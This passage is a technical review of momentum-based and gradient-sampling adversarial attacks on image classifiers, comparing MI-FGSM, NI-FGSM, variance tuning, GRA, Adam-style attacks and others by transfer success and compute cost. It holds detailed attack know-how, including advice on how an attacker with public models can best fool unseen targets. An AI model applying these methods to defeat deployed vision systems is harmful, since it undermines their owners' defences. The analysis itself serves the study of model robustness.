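Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded distance from the original image, and again stopped the attacks at the same cross-entropy. Transfer rose for every optimiser and surrogate. Finally, they tuned the attacks and stopped each one at an RMSE of 15. Almost all the optimisers then transferred about equally well from any given surrogate, so hardly any of momentum's advantage remained when the perturbations were equally long. Chen and colleagues plot this result as four nearly flat lines but give no figure for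 the remaining differences.

An RMSE of 15 is extreme, though. The mean squared change is then 225 out of a possible 256, so most pixels must be close to the limit. Attacks might differ more at 7 or 12, where the size of the change can vary more between pixels. Averaging over nine targets could also obscure gains on some of them. This last experiment fixed the length but not the surrogate loss.

Comparisons with FGSM are stronger evidence against the view that perturbation length alone explains the better transfer. FGSM already makes the longest perturbation the per-pixel budget allows, apart from small effects where pixels reach the ends of their range. Yet MI-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in all 24 of the original single-surrogate comparisons. The L2 attacks by Dong and colleagues also support this conclusion. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and its adversarially trained counterpart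 (the three-model version) as the target, the success rate was 34.6% for one full-length step, 17.5% for ten plain steps and 44.4% for ten steps with momentum. The ten-step attacks cover the full distance only if every step points in the same direction, so the momentum perturbation can't have been longer than the single-step one.

These results suggest that perturbation length explains much of momentum's advantage over the plain iterative attack, but not its advantage over FGSM. A long perturbation also has to point in a useful direction, and MI-FGSM updates its direction at each step, while FGSM uses a single gradient.

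### Transfer as a form of generalisation

Dong and colleagues also compare crafting an adversarial image to training a model. The image corresponds to the parameters, the surrogates to the training data, and success on an unseen model to accuracy on unseen data. On this view, adding surrogates improves transfer for the same reason that adding training data improves generalization, and taking too many steps on one surrogate causes overfitting.

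The analogy with training is weakest for momentum itself. It relies on the claim that momentum usually improves generalisation, but momentum's best-established benefit in training is speed.

Momentum attacks do overfit if they run for long enough. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, ran attacks for 100 steps and found that the momentum attack transferred best at an intermediate step. They therefore compared attacks at their best steps, choosing the step for each image from the results on all the other images. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, PGD had an average success rate of 43.7% over seven ordinary targets, and the momentum attack had 55.5%.

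If momentum only delayed overfitting, choosing the best step for each attack should have removed most of that gap. However, the comparison didn't equalise perturbation length, so part of the gap may come from larger perturbations. The absolute success rates are also higher than a real attacker could expect, because each step was chosen using results from the target model.

### Flat maxima

A more specific version of the analogy compares flat minima in training with flat maxima in attacks. Some researchers associate flat minima, where small changes barely affect the loss, with better generalisation. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a sharp peak of height 5 that falls by d² at distance d, and a flat peak of height 4 that falls by 0.1d². If the target has the same peaks shifted by 2 units, an image at the surrogate's sharp peak has a loss of 1 on the target, and an image at its flat peak has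 a loss of 3.6.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) sets out two ways of looking for such peaks. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss found anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the adversarial image:

maximise over x′ the minimum of J(x″, y) over all x″ within ξ of x′

The alternative is to maximise J(x′, y) − λ‖∇J‖₂, where the gradient is taken at a nearby point and λ weights the penalty. If the gradient is small throughout the neighbourhood, the loss is nearly flat there.

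*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports that penalizing the largest gradient nearby significantly improved transfer from Inception v3 for both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. This supports a link between flatness and transfer, but doesn't show that momentum works by finding flat maxima. If anything, the gain for MI-FGSM shows that momentum leaves room for flatter maxima. To support flatness as the explanation, experiments would have to show that MI-FGSM ends at flatter points than I-FGSM, and that its advantage in transfer shrinks when both end at equally flat points.

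Flatness helps an attack only where the loss is also high, because an image in a flat region of correct predictions is still classified correctly. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) treats balancing flatness and high loss as a significant difficulty. It also defines flatness in terms of small changes to the model's parameters. This is closer to what transfer involves than the two objectives above, which vary the image and keep the model fixed.

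### Interactions between pixels

Wang, Ren and colleagues explain transfer with a quantity from game theory. They treat each pixel's perturbation as a player in a team, and measure the team's success by how far the highest wrong logit exceeds the true class's logit. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible groups of the other players. The interaction between two players is their Shapley value as a pair minus the Shapley values each has when the other is absent. If there are only two pixels, and changing either alone adds 1 while changing both adds 5, their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

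They regard large positive interactions as a sign of overfitting, since many pixels then depend on each other in a pattern tailored to the surrogate. To test this, they crafted perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets and transferred them from one family to the other. Perturbations with smaller interactions transferred better. Every attack stopped at the same L2 length, so differences in length can't explain the correlation. But the test varied the optimiser's penalty settings and didn't compare attacks with and without momentum.

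The link to momentum comes from a proof. For small perturbations, the interaction between pixels a and b is approximately δₐHₐᵦδᵦ, where δ is the perturbation and H is the Hessian. After m plain steps of size α, to first order in H, the perturbation is

δ(plain) ≈ αm · g + α² · (m(m − 1)/2) · Hg

where g is the gradient at the clean image. With the momentum attack used in the proof, it is

δ(momentum) ≈ αm · g + α² · (m(m − 1)/4) · Hg

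The average of all gradients so far changes only half as much as the latest gradient. With ten steps, the coefficient of α²Hg falls from 45 to 22.5. The average interaction also falls if the entries of H are small and certain sums of gradient and Hessian terms are not negative on average. Wang, Ren and colleagues checked the size of H's entries on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, after replacing their activation function with a smooth one.

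The proof covers a variant of MI-FGSM that uses a running average of the gradients instead of their sum and leaves out the L1 normalisation, the clipping and the sign step. Wang, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a proof for all momentum attacks "is still a challenge". Their table of measured interactions has no row for momentum either. On ResNet-34, it gives an average of 0.422 for PGD, 0.097 for an attack that averages gradients over random noise and −0.012 for one that changes how gradients pass through the network.

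Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extend the account to twelve methods. For momentum, they again replace the sum with an average and ignore the normalisation, sign and clipping. They also drop all loss terms beyond the second order and assume that the perturbation doesn't significantly change which units in the network are active. To link smaller interactions to better transfer, they need further assumptions about how two networks differ. They call the mathematical analysis of transfer "an ill-defined problem" because the attacker knows nothing about that difference.

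The proofs for momentum also fail to control for length, because giving both attacks the same total step size doesn't make the perturbations equally long. Zhang and colleagues work with a Hessian that has no negative curvature in any direction, and the two formulas above then make the momentum perturbation shorter. For example, in a single direction of curvature λ with αλ = 0.1, the plain attack moves 14.5 units in ten steps and the momentum attack moves 12.25. Interactions grow with the square of the distance, so momentum reduces them by 29%, entirely because the distance is shorter. With many directions, the plain attack also tilts towards those with the strongest curvature, so the two perturbations differ in direction as well as length. In actual attacks with a per-pixel limit, however, momentum makes the perturbation longer. The proof therefore covers a case that differs from practice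 in perturbation length, which strongly affects transfer.

The same formulas give FGSM's single large step the smallest interactions, because it has no Hg term. Yet FGSM does not transfer better than MI-FGSM, so transfer must depend on more than small interactions.

Direct experiments support the account better than the proof does. When Wang, Ren and colleagues added a penalty on interactions to PGD, the average success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-34 to the same seven targets rose from 43.7% to 68.8%, compared with 55.5% for momentum. Reducing interactions apparently helps transfer, although these attacks limited the change to each pixel rather than fixing the length of the perturbation. It is still unknown whether MI-FGSM reduces interactions.

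### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would make the perturbations equally long without changing the directions each attack found. One way is to run I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on the same pictures and surrogate, keep only the sign of each pixel's final change, and move every pixel by the same amount, say 4, 8, 12 or 16. An odd number of steps would avoid pixels that end where they began. The perturbations would then differ only in their pattern of signs. The comparison should use pairs with similar surrogate loss, because equal length doesn't guarantee equal strength.

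A third perturbation would separate the effect of averaging gradients from that of following a different path. The experimenter would follow I-FGSM's path, add up the normalised gradients along it, and apply the signs of the total to the clean image. This uses accumulated gradients, but takes them only from points that the plain attack visits. The main explanations lead to different expectations:

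| Comparison at equal length and surrogate loss | If length is the cause | If escaping local maxima is the cause | If flatness or small interactions are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM's signs against I-FGSM's signs | Equal transfer | MI-FGSM ahead | MI-FGSM ahead only if its result is flatter or has smaller interactions |
| MI-FGSM's signs against the total along I-FGSM's path | Equal transfer | MI-FGSM ahead | The flatter result, or the one with smaller interactions, ahead |

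To tell the last two columns apart, the experimenter could penalize nearby gradients or interactions in both attacks until the attacks matched on the penalized measure. If the momentum attack still transferred better, its advantage would need another cause, such as the path. The results should also list each target separately, including adversarially trained models, because momentum could help against some networks and make no difference against others.

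## Looking ahead and averaging nearby gradients

MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, at the current image, and adds it to the gradients accumulated from earlier steps. Several later attacks keep the accumulation and the sign step but change which gradients are accumulated. They take the gradient further along the path, average it over many nearby points, or start accumulating gradients before the attack begins. Each change improved transfer to ordinary models in its own paper. But some of these attacks need ten to twenty times as many gradients, and their papers mostly compare them with MI-FGSM at the same number of steps, not the same amount of computation.

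### Taking the gradient further along

With momentum, the record largely determines the next step before the attack computes the next gradient. Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a variant of momentum from 1983, makes use of this by moving along the record first and computing the gradient there. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to MI-FGSM and called the result NI-FGSM:

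x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ
gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(x̃ₜ, y) / ‖∇J(x̃ₜ, y)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line is new. NI-FGSM computes the gradient at x̃ but still steps from xₜ, so it needs one gradient per step, like MI-FGSM.

A single-pixel image shows the effect. Let the surrogate's loss be −|x − 2.5|, which peaks at x = 2.5. The normalised gradient is 1 below the peak and −1 above it. Both attacks start at x = 0, with a step size of 1, μ = 1 and no clipping.

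| Step | MI-FGSM: gradient taken at | Record | New position | NI-FGSM: gradient taken at | Record | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When MI-FGSM passes the peak, its accumulated gradient is 3, so three negative gradients are needed to cancel it. By then the attack has reached position 5, where the loss is as low as at the start. NI-FGSM gets its first negative gradient at step 3, before it has passed the peak, and ends at position 2. If both attacks continued, MI-FGSM would swing between 0 and 5, while NI-FGSM would stay at 2 or 3.

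NI-FGSM is clearly the better optimiser in this example, but the loss is the surrogate's. MI-FGSM's result would more easily fool a target whose loss peaked at 5, and neither attack uses the location of the target's peak. Plain I-FGSM would also end at 2 after six steps, moving from 1 to 2 to 3 and then alternating between 2 and 3. It does as well as NI-FGSM on this loss, but in practice it transfers worse than either momentum attack.

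The example also leaves out a problem of scale. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so after division by the L1 norm, a gradient's entries average 1/268,203 in absolute value. With a step size of 1.6, even a record of ten such gradients would move the look-ahead point by less than 0.0001 per pixel on the scale of 0 to 255. A shift this small could hardly affect success rates, so the programs behind the published results presumably scaled the gradients differently, for instance by dividing by the average absolute value instead of the sum. The scale doesn't matter in MI-FGSM, which uses only the record's signs.

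Lin and colleagues report that NI-FGSM transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 on 52.6% of pictures, compared with 20.7% for I-FGSM. That gap includes the effect of momentum as well as the look-ahead. Their only direct comparison with MI-FGSM is a plot covering 4 to 16 steps and two ordinary targets, in which NI-FGSM was ahead for the same number of steps. Their main tables don't isolate the look-ahead because they combine NI-FGSM with a separate technique, averaging gradients over scaled copies of the picture.

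Wang and He compare NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM more fully in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, using four ordinary models as surrogates, a budget of 16 and ten steps. NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM on 11 of the 12 surrogate-target pairs with an ordinary target, by up to eight points, but did slightly worse on nine of the 12 pairs with an adversarially trained target. Looking ahead along the accumulated gradient seems to help mainly against models trained in the same way as the surrogate.

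### Sampling along the previous gradient

The accumulated gradient may not be the best direction for looking ahead, since it includes gradients from many steps ago. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, tested this with a variant called PI-FGSM. It adds α times the previous gradient to the current image and computes the new gradient at that point. The accumulated gradient still determines the step, and each step still requires only one gradient computation.

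In the one-pixel example, PI-FGSM would end at 5, as MI-FGSM does. On real images, PI-FGSM transferred better than both MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM. Ranking the methods by how well they climb the surrogate's loss in the one-pixel example therefore gives the wrong order for transfer.

Their main attack, EMI-FGSM (for "enhanced momentum"), uses several points along the same line. At each step it computes

ḡₜ = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(xₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁, y)

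and adds the normalised average to the record. Wang, Lin and colleagues used N = 11, with coefficients cᵢ spaced evenly from −7 to 7. The points therefore lie both ahead of the current image and behind it, and the middle one is the current image. There is no previous gradient at the first step, so all eleven points coincide with the clean picture and the attack starts exactly as MI-FGSM does.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps, they report these success rates:

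| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3, adversarially trained (three-model ensemble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 44.5% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| NI-FGSM | 51.9% | 41.0% | 13.4% |
| PI-FGSM | 60.2% | 49.0% | 14.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 72.7% | 59.5% | 20.3% |

On Inception v4, EMI-FGSM gains 28 points over MI-FGSM. PI-FGSM gains almost 16 of those points without any extra gradients, so the tenfold increase in gradients adds only about 12 more. On the adversarially trained target, most of the gain comes from the extra samples, which add 5.4 points to PI-FGSM's 1.5.

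The same pattern holds when the methods attack four ordinary surrogates together. Success rates on that adversarially trained target were 39.7% for MI-FGSM, 52.5% for PI-FGSM and 69.0% for EMI-FGSM.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also varied where they sampled gradients. Sampling along the accumulated gradient instead of the previous gradient did considerably worse. Sampling at random within one step size of the current image also did considerably worse on ordinary models, but slightly better on adversarially trained ones. They suggest that images with random noise may resemble the adversarial images those models saw in training. This is a guess, but random sampling also does well against such models in the next attack.

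The exact spacing of the points matters little. On Inception v4, evenly spaced coefficients gave a success rate of 74.4%, uniformly random ones 74.7% and normally distributed ones 73.0%. The main experiment used the same settings as the evenly spaced run but gave 72.7%, so differences of a point or two are probably not meaningful. The number of points matters more, with success rising quickly up to N = 11 and only slightly after that.

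### Correcting with the neighbourhood

Variance tuning, by Wang and He, samples in all directions at once. At each step it draws N random points from a box around the current image and compares their average gradient with the gradient at the image itself:

vₜ₊₁ = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(xₜ + rᵢ, y) − ∇J(xₜ, y)

The attack adds this difference to the gradient at the following step, before normalisation:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇J(xₜ, y) + vₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y) + vₜ‖₁

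Combining this correction with MI-FGSM gives VMI-FGSM. If one entry of the gradient is 4 at the current image but averages 1 nearby, the correction is 1 − 4 = −3. If the entry is 5 at the next image, the correction reduces it to 2 before it is normalised and added to the accumulated gradient, so a slope much steeper than its surroundings counts for less.

Wang and He call v the "gradient variance", but it is the difference between two gradients and can have either sign, whereas a variance in the usual sense is an average squared deviation and can't be negative. The name comes from methods that speed up training by reducing the random noise in gradients. An attack on one fixed network has no such noise, so the analogy doesn't explain why the correction should help.

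Adding up the corrections gives a simpler description. Let Aₜ be the average gradient around xₜ. With μ = 1 and no normalisation, the record after the step at xₜ is

gₜ₊₁ = A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₜ₋₁ + ∇J(xₜ, y)

Each correction subtracts the single-point gradient that the previous step added, so only the latest one remains, and VMI-FGSM is essentially momentum with averaged gradients. With normalisation, the cancellation is only approximate because each step rescales its gradient by a different amount. The average gradient over a box is the gradient of the average loss over that box, so the attack increases a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss, in which features much narrower than the box mostly disappear.

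Wang and He sample from a box in which each pixel can vary by up to 1.5 times the budget, or 24 for a budget of 16. The sampled points may therefore lie well outside the permitted range, which is harmless because the attack only computes gradients there. With N = 20, each step needs 21 gradients. The twenty sampled gradients from the final step go unused because there is no later step to correct.

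With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attack success rate on Inception v4 rose from 43.6% for MI-FGSM to 71.7% for VMI-FGSM. On an Inception v3 with three-model adversarial training, it rose from 13.1% to 32.8%. EMI-FGSM did about as well as VMI-FGSM on Inception v4 but reached only 20.3% on the adversarially trained model. Adding the NI-FGSM look-ahead to VMI-FGSM's variance tuning raised the success rates on these two targets to 76.5% and 35.0% without computing more gradients.

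Sampling from a narrower box, where each pixel varies by at most a fifth of the budget, still improved transfer markedly. The best width for ordinary targets was 1.5 times the budget, while success on adversarially trained targets was still rising beyond that. Increasing the number of samples, N, from 0 to 20 brought most of the gain, and larger values added little.

The pattern of the perturbation probably matters for this improvement, not just its size. Extra length is a possible reason for the gains from momentum itself, but it is unlikely to explain the improvement here. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues) reports that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and the variance-tuned versions of both change pixels by between 10 and 11 on average, with a budget of 16. The average absolute change isn't quite the L2 length, but if VMI-FGSM's 28-point gain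 came from length, the averages should differ more.

### Filling the record in advance

Global momentum initialisation, an attack by Wang, Chen and colleagues, changes only the starting value of the accumulated gradient. It builds up this value in five preliminary steps, at ten times the normal step size, then takes the usual ten steps from the clean picture.

The preliminary steps are very large. At the usual step size of 1.6, one preliminary step covers the full budget of 16, and the first one produces the FGSM image. The paper's list of settings gives α as 1, which would make the preliminary steps 10 units long. Either way, these gradients come from points much further from the original image than the real attack reaches in its first few steps.

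With μ = 1, the five early gradients keep their full weight, so they make up 5 of the 6 accumulated gradients at the first real step and 5 of the 15 at the last. The whole attack needs 15 gradients, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

With this modest overhead, transfer from Inception v3 rose from 44.4% to 54.1% on Inception v4 and from 34.7% to 43.8% on ResNet-101. Success against the three adversarially trained targets hardly changed, moving by −0.2, 1.0 and 0.6 points. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generally poor transfer to such models and note that the gains are larger when the attack also transforms its input.

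They also say that their attack matches variance tuning in less than a tenth of the time when both use the same input transformations. The averages support this, at 81.3% for theirs and 81.7% for variance tuning over seven models, including the surrogate. But the averages conceal a difference:

| Target (surrogate: Inception v3) | Global initialisation with transformations | Variance tuning with transformations |
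|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 93.4% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (four-model ensemble) | 68.8% | 75.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 53.5% | 62.8% |

The method that computes 15 gradients works better against ordinary models, while the one that computes 210 works better against adversarially trained models. The claimed time saving is plausible, since 15 is about a fourteenth of 210 and the transformations multiply both counts by the same factor.

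### Gradient relevance, PGN and NCS

The gradient relevance attack (GRA), by Zhu and colleagues, also samples 20 random points around the image, but uses them at the current step instead of the next one. It computes the cosine similarity s between the current gradient G and the neighbourhood average Ḡ, then adds a weighted mixture to the record:

W = s · G + (1 − s) · Ḡ

At a similarity of 0.9, most of the weight goes to the current gradient, while at 0.1 most of it goes to the neighbourhood average, which is assumed to be more reliable because it covers twenty points. A version that compares the current gradient with each neighbour separately did slightly worse in most cases.

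GRA also reduces a pixel's step size each time its accumulated gradient changes sign. Zhu and colleagues found that signs still changed often late in an attack, and reasoned that fixed steps keep such pixels from settling at the best value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0 with a step size of 1, its signs are +, +, −, +, −, and each reversal halves the step. The pixel ends at 1.625, whereas with fixed steps it would end at 1. If the sign reverses early, the smaller steps can leave the pixel closer to its starting value than fixed steps would.

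From Inception v3, GRA reached 87.1% on Inception v4 and 58.8% on the adversarially trained Inception v3 (three-model version), compared with 71.7% and 32.8% for VMI-FGSM. Both attacks compute 21 gradients per step, so extra gradients can't explain the gap. The cause is unclear because GRA changes the weighting, the step sizes and the size of the sampling box, in which pixels vary by up to 3.5 times the budget instead of 1.5. Variance tuning was still improving against adversarially trained models as its box grew, so some of GRA's advantage against those models may come from the larger box alone.

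PGN penalises large gradients near the image to find flatter maxima. This changes the attack's objective as well as how it estimates the gradient. The penalty's gradient depends on the Hessian, and the attack can estimate the necessary Hessian-vector product by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Each sampled point therefore requires at least two gradient computations, so a step requires at least twice as many gradient computations as sampled points.

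Neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), an attack from 2024, also relies on points around the current image. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PGN and MI-FGSM, using a 34-layer ResNet as the surrogate, a budget of 8 and ten steps. On Inception v3, MI-FGSM succeeded 36.8% of the time, PGN 59.5% and NCS 62.8%. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, the figures were 15.1%, 32.5% and 34.9%.

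### What the extra gradients cost

For most of these attacks, the number of gradients follows from the algorithm. The success rates below are for transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 with a budget of 16. They come from different papers, but the MI-FGSM figures agree to within one percentage point.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients in ten steps | MI-FGSM in the same paper | This attack |
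|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM (Wang, Lin and colleagues) | 1 | 10 | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| PI-FGSM (Wang, Lin and colleagues) | 1 | 10 | 44.5% | 60.2% |
| Global initialisation (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | 1, plus 5 at the start | 15 | 44.4% | 54.1% |
| EMI-FGSM (Wang, Lin and colleagues) | 11 | 110 | 44.5% | 72.7% |
| VMI-FGSM (Wang and He) | 21 | 210 | 43.6% | 71.7% |
| GRA (Zhu and colleagues) | 21 | 210 | – | 87.1% |

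Tao and colleagues also measured running times on a single graphics processor, again with ten steps and the 34-layer ResNet. I-FGSM took 20.7 seconds and MI-FGSM 20.9, so momentum adds almost no time. NCS took 288.4 seconds, nearly 14 times as long as MI-FGSM, and needed 1.7 times as much memory. If most of the time is spent computing gradients, an NCS step requires about as much gradient computation as 14 steps of MI-FGSM.

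Many attackers could ignore the extra computation. If the run covered all 1,000 pictures in the experiment, NCS took about 0.3 seconds per picture, well within the time limit of the 2017 competition. An attacker also has to craft each perturbation only once. The extra computation matters more for interpreting the results, because an attack with 14 times the computing should beat MI-FGSM even if the attack's sampling method is no better than any other.

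The simplest way to equalise computing time is to let MI-FGSM run for 288 seconds, enough for about 138 steps. The extra steps would probably help little, since they barely helped MI-FGSM in tests by Dong and colleagues, and momentum attacks eventually overfitted in tests by Wang, Ren and colleagues. Extra steps follow a single path further into the surrogate's own weak spots, whereas sampling tests a wider region at each step. If NCS beat MI-FGSM with 138 steps, that would therefore show that sampling is a better use of gradients than more steps, but not that NCS samples well.

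Using more surrogates is a stronger alternative to sampling. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, using three surrogates instead of the best single one raised MI-FGSM's success by 18 to 22 points, with roughly three times the computation. Sampling with VMI-FGSM raised success on Inception v4 by 28 points but required 21 times as many gradients. The two experiments used different targets and starting points, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attacker with several public models should add those first and sample afterwards. Sampling still helps once the surrogates are added. With four surrogates, variance tuning raised success on the adversarially trained Inception v3 (three-model version) from 39.4% to 67.6%.

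An experiment to judge the sampling rules should keep the surrogate fixed and give every attack the same total number of gradients, say 210 per picture. The most useful baseline would be MI-FGSM with each gradient replaced by the plain average of the gradients at 21 random points in the same box. If the sum above is a good approximation, this baseline should come close to VMI-FGSM, and the correction term would add little beyond averaging. EMI-FGSM would have to beat the same baseline to show that the previous gradient is a good direction for sampling, and GRA would have to beat it to show that the similarity weights help. A second comparison at 15 gradients per picture would test whether five extra gradients help more when used for global initialisation than for five more steps of PI-FGSM.

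Even with equal computation, the attacks would distort images by different amounts. Tao and colleagues report the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of attacked images differ from those of clean ones. At the same per-pixel budget, the distance was 30.3 for MI-FGSM, 40.5 for VMI-FGSM, 56.4 for PGN and 60.7 for NCS. MI-FGSM transfers better with a larger budget, so part of its deficit in transfer might disappear if it could distort images as much as NCS does by this measure. The comparison at 210 gradients should therefore also include a version with each attack's budget set to give the same distance.

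## Attacks built on Adam and AdaBelief

Most of the attacks above end each step by taking a sign, so every pixel moves by the same amount however large or steady its gradient is. Four attacks from 2020 and 2021 add second-order momentum, taken from Adam or its variant AdaBelief. This is a running record of squared gradients, and it is supposed to give each pixel its own step size. Carlini and Wagner had already used Adam to run a white-box attack, but these four use it for transfer. All four beat MI-FGSM in their own tests, but in one of them the second-order momentum cannot affect the perturbation, and the other three changed something else at the same time.

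### Adam's second moment and AdaBelief's

Adam uses running averages of the gradients (m, with decay factor β₁) and of their squares (v, with decay factor β₂). AdaBelief keeps m but replaces v with a running average of squared deviations from m:

sₜ = β₂ · sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · (gₜ − mₜ)²

Adam's step is proportional to m/√v and AdaBelief's to m/√s. If one entry of the gradient alternates between 4 and 6 for a long time, its mean (m) is 5 and its root mean square (√v) is 5.1, so Adam's ratio is about 1. The entry deviates from its mean by 1 (√s), so AdaBelief's ratio is 5. If the entry alternates between −4 and 6, both ratios are about 0.2. AdaBelief therefore takes larger steps than Adam where the gradient stays close to its running mean, which AdaBelief uses as a prediction of the gradient.

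This difference has little time to develop in a ten-step attack. The running mean starts at zero, and with β₁ = 0.99 it reaches only about a tenth of a constant gradient's value after ten steps, so the deviation is still about 90% of the gradient and s is not very different from v. With β₁ = 0.9, the usual value in training, the mean reaches about two thirds of the gradient's value.

### Why a sign cancels the scaling

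The square root of a second moment is positive, and dividing a number by a positive number cannot change its sign:

sign(m/√v) = sign(m)

The same holds for s, for the small constant δ that prevents division by zero, and for the factors that correct m and v for starting at zero. An attack that computes a second moment and then applies the sign function takes the same step as it would without the second moment.

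After three steps of the two-pixel sequence, the plain sum of the gradients is m = (1.0, 0.4) and the plain sum of their squares is v = (0.98, 0.78). The ratio m/√v is about (1.01, 0.45). Both entries are positive, as they are for momentum alone, so an attack that steps by the sign of this ratio ends at (3, 3), the same point as MI-FGSM.

The second moment matters only if the final step keeps magnitudes. The table gives the third step under three rules, scaled so that the root mean square change per pixel is 1. The last column repeats the calculation with all of the second pixel's gradients divided by 10.

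| Final step | Original gradients | Second pixel's gradients ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of m | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Proportional to m | (1.31, 0.53) | (1.41, 0.06) |
| Proportional to m/√v | (1.29, 0.58) | (1.29, 0.58) |

When gradients are similar in size, the second moment hardly changes the step. It changes the step a lot when one pixel's gradients are much smaller, because the division removes their scale and leaves only how consistently they point in one direction. An experiment has to compare the last two rules to isolate the effect of the second moment, because comparing the first and third also measures the effect of dropping the sign function. Tao and colleagues object to the sign function on theoretical grounds, and their attack AdaMI instead scales each step with a matrix built from momentum.

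### AI-FGM

The Adam iterative fast gradient method, AI-FGM, keeps magnitudes. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, divide each gradient by its L1 norm, as MI-FGSM does, update m and v, and then take the step

rₜ = mₜ / (√vₜ + δ)
xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + αₜ · rₜ / ‖rₜ‖₂}

They deliberately left out the sign, noting that it would make their update direction equivalent to MI-FGSM's. The decay factors are 0.99 and 0.999, and δ is 10⁻⁸.

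The step size αₜ changes during the attack. Each step receives a share of ε√N, where N is the number of pixel values, in proportion to √(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ), with t starting at 1. For a budget of 16 and ten steps, the root mean square change per pixel value falls from about 3.1 in the first step to 1.0 in the last, before clipping. MI-FGSM moves each value by 1.6 in every step. The first three steps of AI-FGM cover 45% of the total distance, compared with 30% for MI-FGSM. The first step is also close to a sign step, because m and √v are then both proportional to the size of the same gradient.

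Yin and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all seven of their models classified correctly. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, they report these success rates:

| Target model | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | AI-FGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 27.5% | 54.3% | 60.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.0% | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 44.0% | 50.2% |
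| Inception v3, adversarially trained (three-model ensemble) | 6.2% | 13.9% | 17.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (four-model ensemble) | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 1.8% | 6.5% | 8.5% |

AI-FGM beat MI-FGSM on all 24 pairs of surrogate and target, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. When four ordinary surrogates were used together, its average success rate on the three adversarially trained models was 46.6%, compared with 39.5% for MI-FGSM and 37.1% for NI-FGSM.

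The gain is consistent, but AI-FGM differs from MI-FGSM in three ways: it uses a second moment, it takes L2-normalised steps instead of sign steps, and it takes its longest steps first. Longer early steps alone could help, since a pixel that reverses later loses less of the distance it has covered. Isolating the effect of the second moment would require a comparison with first-order momentum using the same step sizes, L2 normalisation and clipping, which is missing.

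In a sweep over the two decay factors, transfer from Inception v3 depended more on β₁ than on β₂ and was best with both close to 1. The running average of gradients therefore seems to matter more than the running average of squares. But β₁ and β₂ also set the step sizes, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of either average.

Yin and colleagues also replaced Nesterov momentum with Adam in three attacks that transform the input, crafting all the adversarial examples on Inception v3. Average success on adversarially trained models rose by 2.9, 11.3 and 10.7 points for the three attacks. The benefit evidently depends a good deal on the rest of the attack, and these gains too include the effect of the changes to the step.

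### AB-FGSM restores the sign

*Generalizing Adversarial Examples by AdaBelief Optimizer* (2021) introduced AB-FGSM, which puts AdaBelief into I-FGSM and keeps the sign:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + αₜ · sign(mₜ / (√sₜ + δ))}

Here m and s include the correction for starting at zero. The attack also carries forward the larger of successive second moments, as another variant of Adam does. None of this changes the sign of the update, so AB-FGSM moves each pixel in the direction of the sign of m. With β₁ = 0.99, that is the sign of a sum of gradients with a decay factor of 0.99. MI-FGSM uses a decay factor of 1 and normalises each gradient first. The only other difference between the attacks is the length of their steps.

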